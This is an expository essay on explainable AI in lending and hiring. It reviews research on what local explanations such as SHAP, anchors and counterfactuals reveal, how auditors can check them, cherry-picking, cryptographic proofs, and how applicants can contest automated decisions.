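The same pattern holds for methods that cover a wider range of inputs than a gradient does. One such method gives an anchor, which is a rule such as "income below £30,000 and debt above £10,000", along with the rule's precision, which is the share of applications fitting the rule that get the same decision. The table summarises the main results, which also depend on technical conditions such as how many applications the complexity measure uses.

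| Explanation | Not informative if the outsider knows only that the model is | Informative if the outsider knows that the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | differentiable, a polynomial of any degree, or a line with ripples | linear, a polynomial of limited degree and coefficients, or a function whose slope is limited and changes gradually |
| Interventional SHAP | a decision tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one per feature | a tree of limited depth |
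| Anchor with precision below 100% | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | – | a tree of any depth |
| Ordinary counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth, or a function of limited steepness if the bank also gives the new score |
| Closest possible counterfactual | – | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

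The result for SHAP is the least obvious, because SHAP averages scores over much of the population. With 20 features, an applicant gets 20 SHAP values, which combine more than a million averages, one for each subset of features. These values depend only on the model's overall average score and its scores for applications that exactly match the applicant's in at least one feature. A deep enough tree can fit the coin labels in tiny regions where no application shares a feature value with the applicant's, so the SHAP values don't limit how well the tree can fit those labels.

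SHAP is uninformative even for additive models built from deep trees, where it recovers each feature's contribution exactly. The applicant learns what their debt of £12,000 contributed, but not what a debt of £11,000 would have contributed.

The explanations that work for complicated models cover a region of inputs. An anchor with 100% precision guarantees the same decision for practically everyone who fits the rule. If a counterfactual is the closest possible one, the model must also refuse every application closer to the applicant's. However, the software that banks can use searches for a nearby counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the closest. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest that developers disclose that the model is simple or smooth, or else state how far an explanation holds, as explanation cards do.

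This theory concerns what people can infer about other applications, so an explanation that is uninformative in this sense can still be useful. An applicant may need to know only that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. But someone who earns £50,000 can treat that explanation as proof that the bank has the wrong income figure only if a higher income never lowers the score.

The theory also establishes only whether an explanation is informative, not how informative it is. If β is the limit on how quickly the slope can change, then at β = 0 the function is a straight line, and one score and one gradient reveal all of it. With no limit, the gradient reveals nothing useful. Günther and colleagues don't know which values in between would make gradients useful in practice, but they still find it hard to imagine that current local methods could be appropriate under the AI Act without additional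 information. That conclusion is convincing for feature attributions, which applicants can use only by generalising, but too sweeping for a counterfactual that the bank presents as a single fact.

### Checking explanations against other people's decisions

An applicant must also consider whether the explanation is true. Suppose a bank tells a refused applicant that its model refuses nearly everyone with an income below £30,000 and a debt above £10,000. A consumer group with records of 10,000 other decisions can look for people who fit this description. If it finds 200 and the bank approved 60 of them, the explanation is wrong for 30% of the 200. If it finds nobody, it can't use these records to test the explanation.

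Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many decisions such a check requires. They treat an explanation as a region around the applicant plus a simple rule that should predict the model's decisions there. Anchors, gradients and LIME fit this description, but SHAP doesn't, because it has no clear region. The auditor receives randomly drawn applications, each with its decision and explanation, and must estimate what share of the explanations have an error rate above a threshold γ.

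The number of decisions an auditor needs depends mainly on λ, the share of all applicants who fall within the smallest region. Let ε₁ be the auditor's tolerance for error in the threshold γ, ε₂ the tolerance in the final estimate, and ε the larger of the two. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that with only c₀/(ε·λ^(1 − c₁ε)) decisions, where c₀ and c₁ are constants, every auditing method has some model and set of explanations for which it gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time. They also describe a method that succeeds with about 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²) decisions, leaving out constants and logarithms. For small tolerances, both numbers grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, so an explanation that covers one applicant in a million takes about a thousand times as much data to check as one that covers one in a thousand.

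The region an explanation covers tends to shrink as the number of features grows. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example where the data lie on three concentric spheres and the model rejects cases on the middle sphere and accepts those on the other two. Any explanation that uses a straight boundary for a point on the outer sphere must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover at most 3^(1 − d) of the data, where d is the number of features. That is about one case in 20,000 with ten features and one in 1.2 billion with twenty, so a bank would have far too few customers to supply the decisions an auditor needs.

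Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that explanations are trustworthy, and that auditors need more access to the model. The spheres are an extreme case, though, and they accept that anchors can be auditable for tables with few features. Their auditor also cannot choose which applications to examine. A supervisor who could invent applications could submit a thousand inside the region and count the refusals. The bounds therefore mainly limit people who pool the letters they have received. Even a successful check would show only that the explanations agree with the decisions, and they could still mislead in some other way.

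### When explanations make an audit cheaper

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) showed that explanations can greatly reduce the work of an audit if the provider is truthful. In its setting, an auditor chooses which applications to submit and tests whether the model is sensitive to a certain feature, such as sex. Without explanations, the auditor submits pairs of applications that differ only in that feature and looks for a pair with different results. If 1% of all pairs would get different results, the auditor needs about 300 random pairs to have a 95% chance of finding one.

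A single counterfactual is enough to reveal the relative weights of a linear model. Such a model approves an application when w·x + b is above zero, where w is the list of weights, and the shortest route from a refusal to an approval runs in the direction of w. If the weights for income, debt and sex are 3, −4 and 0, the closest counterfactual changes income and debt in the ratio 3 to −4 and leaves sex unchanged. A feature that stays the same must have a weight of zero. This is consistent with the warning by Wachter and colleagues that a counterfactual which leaves race unchanged proves nothing about race, because the inference works only when the auditor knows the model is linear and the method finds the shortest straight-line route. Under the distance measure they prefer, many influential features would stay unchanged.

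For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues used the path of questions that led to each decision as the explanation. The auditor changes one answer at a time to explore other branches until the feature appears. The table gives the average number of queries in some of their experiments.

| Data and feature | Levels in the tree | Queries with explanations | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
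| Census incomes, gender | 9 | 11 | 248 |
| Credit card defaults, sex | 9 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit card defaults, sex | 15 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest types, wilderness area | 15 | 2 | 9 |

Anchors helped less reliably. In the worst case, they did not reduce the number of queries the auditor needed, but typical anchors for a linear model of census incomes cut that number by more than half.

These savings depend on simple models and honest answers. If the company answers every query with a model other than the one it actually uses, the auditor can't detect it from the answers. If the predictions are real but the explanations are false, the auditor can check the explanations, but this may take more queries than they save. Estimating an anchor's precision to within 0.01 takes on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 samples. Without any explanations, finding a sensitive feature that affects 1% of pairs takes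 on the order of 1/0.01 = 100 pairs. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise auditors who expect false anchors to test the model directly.

### When the bank and the applicant want different things

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that refused borrowers should expect the bank to have an incentive to choose an explanation nobody can contest, because they may use the explanation against it. Developers debugging their own model want the most revealing explanation they can get, as does a company building a diagnostic tool with doctors. People who deal with each other for years also have a reason to be truthful, since a lie may lose them trust later, but a refused borrower may never deal with the bank again.

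The bank can choose from many true or defensible explanations, so it doesn't need to lie. Using a common type of model on the German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Counterfactuals also depend on the model, since fewer than half of those that worked for one model also worked for another that had reached the same decision. In a separate test on medical data, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but even in those cases their SHAP values could be quite different. The bank also chooses the explanation method, its settings and SHAP's comparison data, and companies can manipulate explanations to hide discrimination.

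Bordt and colleagues argue that an external examiner should ignore the bank's explanations. Even the simplest check of an explanation requires running the model, and an examiner who can run the model can test it directly for discrimination. With the source code and training data, the examiner could also confirm that the bank had implemented its explanation method properly, but not that the explanation was the right one, because several methods may be equally defensible.

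This argument is strong for supervisors, and the figures from *XAudit* support it. It is weaker for applicants, who can't run the model and may need a reason for a particular refusal. An examiner helping an applicant would probably change a detail in the application and run it again, which produces a counterfactual. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, but say the important question is who designs them. Their argument therefore counts more against letting the bank choose the explanation than against giving one. The bank's and the applicant's interests also aren't always opposed. A bank gains nothing by refusing a good customer because of a typing error, so it has less reason to hide such an error than to hide discrimination.

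### Detecting cherry-picked counterfactuals

Choosing a convenient explanation is cherry-picking only if there is a standard for which explanation the bank should have given. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) provide one in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. They take every counterfactual that the bank's models and methods produce for an applicant and rank them by a rule, such as preferring the fewest changes. A counterfactual is cherry-picked if the bank reports it even though another ranks higher.

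In their example, a lender says it prefers explanations that change few features. It tells a woman that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. The model would also have approved her if she had been a man, with nothing else changed, so by its own rule the lender should have told her that. The explanation she got was true, and she was accepted when she reapplied two years later, so she had no reason to suspect anything.

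Hinns and colleagues tested how easily an auditor could detect such a choice, using census data and a provider that avoided counterfactuals involving sex, relationship or marital status. Even when the auditor had the code and could rerun everything, the result depended on which ranking rule the provider claimed to use. Discrepancies appeared within the first ten cases if the provider claimed to report the closest counterfactual. If it claimed to report the one with the fewest changes, an auditor who stopped at ten cases would have found no discrepancies and cleared the provider, although there were eight in the first 100.

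Detection is harder if the auditor doesn't know the random seeds, the starting numbers that determine a program's random choices. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, where one run in each pair was barred from changing the sensitive features. In 25 pairs, the restricted run produced counterfactuals with fewer changes on average. The restriction had led an imperfect search to better results, so an auditor can't detect cherry-picking by looking for poor explanations.

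People who see only the explanations have almost no chance of checking them, unless they know that the model is simple. For example, if a bank says it uses a linear model of income and gender, but its explanations imply that a higher income helps men and hurts women, then either that claim or at least one of the explanations is false.

An auditor can prove cherry-picking by finding one counterfactual that ranks higher than the one the bank reported, but ruling it out requires knowing every alternative. Rerunning the bank's program can confirm that it produces the reported explanation, but not whether the bank first tried other seeds or methods without disclosing them. Hinns and colleagues therefore want fields such as banking to have shared standards that fix the ranking rule, the method and the seeds in advance. This is more promising than trying to detect the choice afterwards. An auditor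 who mainly wants to know whether gender affects decisions can more easily change the gender on a sample of applications and run them again.

### Access to the model and its training records

The access an auditor needs depends on what they want to establish. Permission to submit invented applications is enough to check a counterfactual, measure how often the model rejects applications from different groups, or see whether changing one feature changes decisions. An auditor who also has the code, weights and training data can retrain the model without a suspicious feature or recalculate the explanations independently.

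Recalculation has recently become more practical. Software usually estimates SHAP values, so a difference between the bank's figure and the auditor's might be only estimation error. *Verified SHAP* (2026) presents an algorithm that computes exact SHAP values for neural networks. If the exact calculation would take too long, the algorithm instead gives proven lower and upper bounds for each value. It handles far larger problems than earlier exact methods, although the paper describes the work as only a first step. If the proven bounds for debt were −0.27 and −0.24 and the bank had reported −0.10, the auditor would know that the bank's figure was wrong. Even an exact SHAP value would have the same limits on what an outsider can infer from it.

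Training records would help an examiner check the choices that Bordt and colleagues describe, because they could show which other models the bank trained and why it rejected them. The examiner might still struggle to prove that choosing one of two equally accurate models was improper. Courts and authorities in the EU can already examine material that a company considers a trade secret, and an accredited intermediary could do so routinely. All of them would need assurance that the model they received was the one that made the decisions.

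### Proving how the bank computed an explanation

Cryptography can provide part of that assurance without revealing the model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a bank proves to each customer that it calculated a LIME explanation as it said it would. The bank first publishes a commitment, which is a string of characters calculated from the model's weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the bank can't later find different weights that match it. The bank then gives the customer a zero-knowledge proof, a short file that shows that a statement about the hidden weights is true without revealing anything else about them.

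The bank first commits to its model and either commits to LIME's settings or publishes them. When a customer applies, the customer's software sends a random number, which the bank combines with a secret number it fixed earlier. The result determines which altered applications LIME uses, so the bank can't keep drawing samples until it likes the explanation. The bank then sends the decision, the explanation and the proof. The proof covers the sampling, the model's score for each sample, the weights given to the samples and the fit of the linear model. To save time, the proof shows that the linear model is close enough to the best possible fit instead of repeating the search for that fit.

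In experiments with 300 altered applications per explanation, the bank's computer took up to about a minute and a half to produce the proof. The customer's computer took about 0.12 seconds to check it, and the proof file was at most about 13 kilobytes. A version that first looks for the decision boundary, which can give more meaningful explanations, took almost five minutes. These times and file size are acceptable for a loan, but the models were small. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the other models combined five or six decision trees.

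These proofs require far more computation for large models. According to *zkComposer* (2026), one system took 147.7 seconds to prove a language model's output of 64 tokens (short pieces of text), which the same machine had generated in less than a tenth of a second. If each of LIME's 300 samples needed such a proof, one explanation would take more than 12 hours. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applied proofs to DeepSeek-V3, a very large language model, but describes the work as computationally intensive. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs, and judged that they still needed research before they could be used with the largest models.

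A valid proof rules out some serious kinds of cheating, such as using one model for the decision and another for the explanation, or switching models for particular customers. But LIME can still be unfaithful even when the bank runs it correctly. The bank could also have tried many settings and committed to the most convenient ones, so a regulator would still need to set standards for them. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues add that the proof offers no protection if the bank trained the model to mislead, and that guarding against this would require a separate proof of how the bank trained it.

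Researchers are working on such proofs. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a company commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can then ask questions about the data or the model and receive a proof with each answer. Another system in the survey proves that a company trained a decision tree under a fairness constraint. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends proofs of training to large language models.

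For supervisors, a proof about the bank's decisions may be more useful than a proof about its explanations. *ZK-SR117* (2026) proposes that banks prove their fair-lending statistics to an examiner without handing over the model. The examiner helps choose which records the bank must include, so the bank can't select favourable ones. But the current implementation doesn't let the examiner independently check that the statistics came from the weights the bank discloses. A proof could be mathematically valid and still describe the wrong model, so someone has to check what the commitment covers before relying on the proof.

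### Records along the chain of suppliers

Access and proofs are of little use if nobody can reconstruct the decision. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) points out that an AI-assisted refusal may involve a lender, a software company, a cloud service and the developer of the underlying model. The company that must explain the decision often doesn't have the evidence it needs. Its logs may contain what it sent to the AI service and what came back, but not the model's version, its instructions, the documents it retrieved or the threshold that turned its output into a refusal.

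Suppliers also update their models, so a system that a bank tested in April may behave differently by October. An applicant who complains in October about a refusal in April needs a test of the April system. If the bank runs the altered application through the current system, the result may be accurate for that system but irrelevant to the refusal. Doshi-Velez and colleagues counted the ability to repeat a decision exactly as an advantage of software over loan officers, but this is possible only if every company in the chain has kept its part of the earlier system.

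A lender can deal with much of this when it buys the system. Its contracts can require each supplier to record the version and settings behind every decision, to keep old versions available for as long as customers can complain, and to give an auditor access to them. These measures are simpler than a zero-knowledge proof, but most of the checks in this section depend on them. The lender could also publish a cryptographic commitment to each day's records. An auditor could then confirm that nobody had altered the records since, but not that they were complete when the lender committed to them.

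## Whether an explanation can show that a decision was right

Even if an auditor confirmed that a bank's explanation for refusing a loan was accurate in every detail, the applicant still wouldn't know whether the refusal was a mistake. To find out, someone would have to compare the decision with the facts about the applicant and with evidence about who repays loans. They would also need to know why the model depends on each input, and people easily misread those reasons.

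### A feature that matters to the model but not to the outcome

Suppose a bank's model uses the balance of an applicant's current account. Careful borrowers tend to keep more money there, so the balance helps to predict repayment. But everyone's balance is higher just after payday. The date people were last paid has nothing to do with whether they will repay, yet a good model will use it because it indicates how much of the balance is salary that has just arrived. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. It has no statistical relationship with the outcome, but it improves predictions by removing noise from another feature that is related to the outcome.

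Haufe and colleagues use an example with two features to show how suppressors affect explanations. In the loan case, let z be +1 for borrowers who will repay and −1 for those who will default, with equal numbers of each. The balance is x₁ = z + η₁ and the recency of the last payday is x₂ = η₂, both measured relative to their averages. The noise terms η₁ and η₂ have variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. Only x₁ contains z, so only the balance is related to repayment.

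The best linear model subtracts the part of the noise in x₁ that x₂ can predict. Its weights are in the ratio 1 to −c·s₁/s₂, where c is the correlation (0.8) and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise (about 0.894 and 0.707). This ratio is about 1 to −1.01. Scaling the weights so that their squares add up to 1 gives about 0.70 for the balance and −0.71 for payday. The subtraction cuts the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.8 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.288. This raises accuracy from about 87% with the balance alone to about 97%, although payday alone predicts no better than chance.

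An applicant with a balance of 0.5 and a payday recency of 1.2, which is very recent, gets a score of 0.70 × 0.5 − 0.71 × 1.2, or about −0.50. The bank refuses because the score is below zero. Interventional SHAP gives +0.35 to the balance and −0.85 to payday, which faithfully describes the calculation. A loan officer who knows that payday has no bearing on repayment might take this as proof that the model is broken, but no linear model could do better. A counterfactual explanation would be that the bank would have approved the applicant with the same balance if the last payday had been longer ago. That is true, but waiting two weeks would probably not help, because the balance would fall as well.

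Faithfulness tests don't detect the problem. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for the credit that several methods give each feature. With the numbers above, the formulas give these values.

| Method | Balance | Payday |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, which are also the gradients | 0.70 | −0.71 |
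| Deletion test: extra squared error after setting the feature's weight to zero | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Permutation test: extra squared error after shuffling the feature's values among applicants | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Pattern: covariance between the feature and the model's output | above 0 | 0 |

Pattern, a method that Haufe and others proposed in 2014, gives payday a value of zero because the model has removed the effect of payday from its output. But Pattern measures something different from the other methods. Changing the payday in this applicant's file would change the decision, and nobody could tell that from the zero.

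### What it means when an explanation names a protected characteristic

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a medical version of the problem. A marker in the body indicates a disease that is equally common in both sexes, but the marker's normal level differs between them. Suppose it reads 10 in healthy women and 14 in healthy men, and the disease adds 3. With the marker alone, a cut-off of 12 would wrongly diagnose every healthy man, and a cut-off of 15 would miss every sick woman. A model that also knows the patient's sex can subtract 4 from the men's readings and get every case right.

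A faithful explanation of the better model will show that sex affected the diagnosis. A doctor might wrongly infer that the disease is linked to sex, and a regulator might wrongly infer that the model is biased against men or women. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about hiring, where a model may put weight on a protected characteristic either to exploit it or to cancel its influence on something else.

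A regulator therefore needs data as well as an explanation. It could check whether the outcome differs between the groups, then have the developer retrain the model without the characteristic and see which group's error rates rise. These checks wouldn't establish whether the model is lawful, since a law that forbids any use of sex also forbids using it as a correction.

Interpretable models share this difficulty. The model with weights of 0.70 and −0.71 is simple enough for anyone to read, but its weights don't show why it includes payday. If the two features were independent, the same weights would mean that each supplied its own evidence about repayment. Haufe and colleagues report that models of the same kind as the explainable boosting machine can be misread in the same way. A short model has fewer features to investigate, but any of them could still be a suppressor.

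### Three meanings of a correct decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what an applicant who was refused a loan would have to show to get the decision reversed. They judge the bank by its own principles, which are to lend to people who will repay and to accept a certain risk of being wrong. Suppose the bank lends when the chance of repayment is above 0.80, and its model puts an applicant's chance at 0.76.

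Freiesleben and colleagues call the refusal normatively correct only if the applicant would have defaulted, which nobody can observe when the bank decides. The refusal is epistemically correct if the true share of people with her features who repay is at most 0.80. The bank's actual decision may differ from both the normatively and the epistemically correct one, because the bank can only estimate that share and its record of her features may contain mistakes.

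A decision can easily be correct in one sense and wrong in the other. If 0.76 is the true figure, the bank's policy requires a refusal, even though 76 of every 100 such applicants would have repaid. A refused applicant who says she would have repaid is then probably right, even though the bank followed its rule. She could object that the 0.80 threshold is too strict, but that objection is about how much risk the bank should take, which Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside.

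They distinguish four things that an applicant might be able to show, listed here from strongest to weakest.

| What the applicant shows | Their term | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal misjudged whether she would repay | Normative contestability | Facts that the model left out |
| The refusal was wrong given her true features and the accepted risk | Epistemic contestability | Wrong data, or equally good models that disagree |
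| The model makes a wrong decision about someone similar | Somewhere contestability | A counterfactual or an anchor, with a sound intuition |
| The model's estimate is wrong for someone similar | Somewhere inaccuracy | LIME, with a sound intuition |

Only the top two levels give the bank a reason to reverse its decision, because nearly every model makes mistakes about somebody.

### Why explanations show only an error nearby

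People usually defend explanations on the grounds that applicants can compare them with what they know about the world. Freiesleben and colleagues tested this idea on the German credit data with a large decision tree. One applicant was refused a loan of 1,344 Deutsche Marks but would have been granted one of 1,382. LIME likewise gave the requested amount a positive weight, 0.0614, which would suggest that borrowing more makes an applicant a safer credit risk.

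Most people would agree that two nearly identical applications deserve the same decision. If they are right here, the model made a mistake, but the mistake may have been approving the larger loan rather than refusing the smaller one. The example also makes the case for intuition look stronger than it is, because the tree was grown without a depth limit. It was 68% accurate on data in which 70% of borrowers were good risks, so approving everyone would have been more accurate.

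Freiesleben and colleagues then construct a case in which the intuitions are sound and the decision is still correct. Their model has one feature, x, which equals the applicant's true chance of repaying, and the cut-off is 0.5. The model estimates this chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise. Above 0.5, its estimate therefore falls as x increases, when it should keep rising.

| Explanation and sound intuition | Applicant | Decision | Where the error is |
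|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual: a tiny increase in x would bring approval. Similar people should get the same decision. | x = 0.20, estimate 0.40 | Refused, correctly | At x = 0.26 the model estimates 0.52 and wrongly approves. |
| LIME: a higher x lowers the estimate. It should raise it. | x = 0.60, estimate 0.80 | Approved, correctly | The estimates are wrong, but every decision nearby is right. |
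| Anchor: the model approves everyone from 0.26 to 0.75. People below 0.5 should be refused. | x = 0.55, estimate 0.90 | Approved, correctly | At x = 0.49 the model estimates 0.98 and wrongly approves. |

Intuitions can also be wrong. A lender may have good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, and a very high income may come from unstable self-employment.

The proofs cover applicants who have only a general rule of thumb. Someone who also knew that approving the 1,382-mark loan was correct could combine this with the rule about similar people and conclude that the refusal was wrong. An explanation can therefore help an applicant contest a decision, but the explanation and a rule of thumb are not enough without knowledge about repayment from another source.

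### Evidence that can overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that bear on the applicant's own case. The table shows how each applies to the file that scored 0.76 against a cut-off of 0.80.

| Evidence | What it adds to the file | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good models disagree | The bank trains 20 models by the same process | 12 refuse and 8 approve |
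| Wrong data | The debt is £4,000, not £40,000 | The same model gives 0.88 |
| A neglected fact | A signed contract for a permanent job, which the form has no field for | A loan officer estimates 0.85 |

The clearest case is a refusal based on wrong data. If the applicant proves the true figure with a loan statement, and the bank reruns its model and gets a score above the cut-off, the bank could defend the refusal only by arguing that its own model is unreliable. Some mistakes don't change the decision, however. If correcting an outdated address moved the score from 0.76 to 0.77, the refusal would stand. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want applicants to see the data the bank used and to run the model on a limited number of altered inputs.

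A neglected fact is harder to assess because the model cannot use it. The applicant has to explain why the job contract raises her chance of repaying, and a person at the bank has to decide by how much. Freiesleben and colleagues support considering such facts by appealing to the principle that people should base beliefs on all the available evidence. They also offer a proof that, with ideal models, extra evidence never increases the expected number of decisions that are wrong in fact.

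That proof works for a cut-off of 0.5 but not for every cut-off. Suppose 200 applicants look alike and 85% of them would repay. At a cut-off of 0.80, the bank approves them all and makes 30 mistakes, all bad loans. New evidence then splits them into 100 people with a 95% chance of repaying and 100 with a 75% chance. The bank approves the first group and refuses the second, which results in 5 bad loans and 75 wrongful refusals, or 80 mistakes. But a cut-off of 0.80 treats a bad loan as four times as costly as a wrongful refusal, so the bank's total cost falls from 120 to 95. Considering new facts can therefore lower the bank's costs while increasing wrongful refusals. Applicants will also tend to submit only facts that help them, and a loan officer has to allow for that.

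Some mistakes are unavoidable, however much evidence is available. Freiesleben and colleagues mention a loan applicant whose known circumstances all point to default, but who later wins the lottery and repays.

### How much disagreement between models proves

The models in Rudin's Rashomon set are about equally accurate overall but can disagree about individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Of the 20 models, 8 approve this applicant and 12 refuse her, so at least 40% are wrong whichever decision is right. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the smaller share, here 40%, is always a lower bound on the chance that a model drawn at random from the same process decides wrongly, provided the applicant's data are accurate.

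This does not mean that her refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) stresses that disagreement shows whether a prediction could have been different, not whether it is correct. Agreement doesn't prove correctness either, since 20 models trained on the same faulty records can all make the same mistake. However, the same paper cites a finding that, over many cases, two independently trained models disagree at roughly the same rate as each makes errors.

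Disagreement is therefore a strong reason to review a case but a weaker reason to reverse it. The argument for reversal is that the bank can't justify a refusal by pointing to its chosen model if it has no grounds for preferring that model to the eight that approve. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) quotes earlier researchers who called this a "crisis of justifiability", and proposes correcting models against data held back from training so that they disagree less. A bank that did so should still disclose how much the models disagreed before the correction.

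*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found that even when many good models exist, their predictions may overlap so much that disagreement is far less severe than a worst-case analysis suggests. It adds that where the disagreement falls relative to the cut-off can help in choosing a remedy. If the 20 scores run from 0.77 to 0.83, the applicant is a borderline case, and the bank could adopt a rule of deciding such cases in the applicant's favour. If they run from 0.40 to 0.95, the models have very little information about people like her, and the bank should probably collect more.

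Banks could also make disagreement look smaller than it is. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that training twice on the same data can give different models when the process involves chance and the class of models is not convex. Changing the random seed makes practically no difference to an ordinary linear model, so a bank could train one 20 times with different seeds and report perfect agreement. Freiesleben and colleagues want the comparison models to be a random sample of plausible, accurate ones, chosen without regard to the applicant's features. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) suggests also checking the original decision against the models' predictions on slightly altered copies of the case.

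Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, would require providers to do this work. The provider would retrain its model with different seeds, settings or samples of the data, keep the versions with similar accuracy, and tell the deployer how much their predictions for each person differ. A loan officer could then look more closely at the contested cases. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the AI Act already supports this because it requires providers to report accuracy for specific persons as well as for whole datasets. The act doesn't mention disagreement between models, and the standards that will define accuracy are unfinished, so the paper proposes a way to comply rather than describing an established duty.

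### When an explanation is enough to demand a review

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard for contestability. They distinguish evidence sufficient to overturn a decision from evidence sufficient to trigger a review, and they count a decision as contestable if the applicant can show a serious possibility of error. Their disagreement with Freiesleben and colleagues is therefore partly about what "contestable" means. An odd counterfactual may justify asking a person to look at an applicant's file, even though it doesn't prove that the bank was wrong.

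They also differ in substance on discrimination. Huang and Grote imagine Kenji, a rejected job applicant who would have been hired with one more year of experience, and also if he had been white. The second counterfactual shows that this particular decision depended on race, not that there was an error in a similar case. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji may use it to demand that the employer revoke the decision, even if the employer's software rates the extra year as a smaller change. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately left such ethical grounds out of their analysis, so their results don't contradict this argument.

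The suppressor example complicates Kenji's case because a model can depend on a protected characteristic to correct another feature. This is a good reason for the counterfactual to trigger a review, in which the employer would have to explain the dependence. Kenji wouldn't need to know anything about the training data.

People may never be given the counterfactual they need. An applicant might be rejected for being neither white nor male, even though changing only one of these characteristics would make no difference. With three sensitive characteristics, there are 7 combinations of changes to check, and with ten there are 1,023. Some counterfactuals are also meaningless without further facts. Kyle Behm, an American job applicant with bipolar disorder, did badly on employers' personality tests. To build a case, he needed to know that a better result would have got him an interview, but he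 also needed to show that the result reflected his illness and that the illness didn't affect his work.

Explanations can help people see which overlooked fact to raise. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a model that is 95% accurate predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual explanation is that he would not be if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the pattern is reasonable in general. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. Without the explanation, he would have had no reason to mention the disorder. He also had to know a good deal about iron to make the connection, and most people wouldn't make it.

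Huang and Grote agree that counterfactuals are a poor tool for finding wrong data. If a bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio for a mortgage applicant, a counterfactual exposes the mistake only if it includes that ratio. Asking the applicant to confirm the record takes less effort and catches every error she can recognise.

Huang and Grote propose a remedy close to that of Freiesleben and colleagues. Applicants would choose their own altered inputs and run them through the model a limited number of times, with help from a case worker who knows the field and has seen earlier disputes. The number is limited because enough queries could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private data. Case workers cost money, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is reasonable.

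### From describing a rule to judging it

Even when everyone agrees on what a model does, someone has to decide whether that is a good basis for decisions. Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually make this judgment by intuition, without noticing. Their best example is a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and associated asthma with a lower risk. Doctors could see at once that something was wrong. The pattern in the records was real, because patients with asthma came to hospital earlier and received faster, more focused treatment. But a hospital that used the model to decide who could safely go home would have put patients with asthma in danger.

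This case shows that the criterion Haufe and colleagues use is not sufficient, as they acknowledge. Asthma was statistically related to survival, so an explanation method that marked it as important would have met the criterion, but asthma was still a bad reason to withhold treatment. Judging the model required knowing why the relationship existed and how the hospital planned to use the prediction.

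Intuition worked because doctors understand both asthma and pneumonia. Selbst and Barocas ask how doctors would have judged a model that relied on skin cancer instead. The link might be an accident of the data or a real discovery, and no doctor could tell which by looking at it. A study of employees found that those who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. An employer could explain clearly that its hiring model uses browser choice, and applicants would still not know whether that was fair.

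In a well-known experiment, LIME showed that a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Selbst and Barocas admit that while writing their article they disagreed about which animal was pictured in the snow, so the opposite mistake would have seemed just as easy to explain. As a remedy, they propose that developers write documentation, which would also record the options they rejected. Huang and Grote similarly expect experts and a model's developers, rather than a refused applicant, to justify the model as a whole.

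### What to check besides faithfulness

Checking whether decisions are good can't replace checking whether explanations are faithful. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for everyone in the data. Gender influenced one model, while the other relied on income and tax history. Comparing their decisions on those data couldn't reveal this difference, but a faithful explanation could.

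For the model as a whole, the bank should add evidence about what each feature that often appears in its explanations does. It can test whether the feature is related to repayment, retrain the model without it, and record whether the model uses it as evidence or to correct another feature. The bank could then explain that it used the last payday only to adjust the account balance, which an applicant would find much less puzzling than a large negative number.

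For a single refusal, the most useful additions are to send the applicant the data the bank used along with the explanation, rerun the model on any corrected figure, and give a member of staff the authority to act on facts the model doesn't use. These steps are simple. Retraining 20 versions of a small loan model also takes little computing, though it would take a lot for a very large model. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that these duties are a burden, but reply that a lender unable to support challenges should perhaps not automate the decision.

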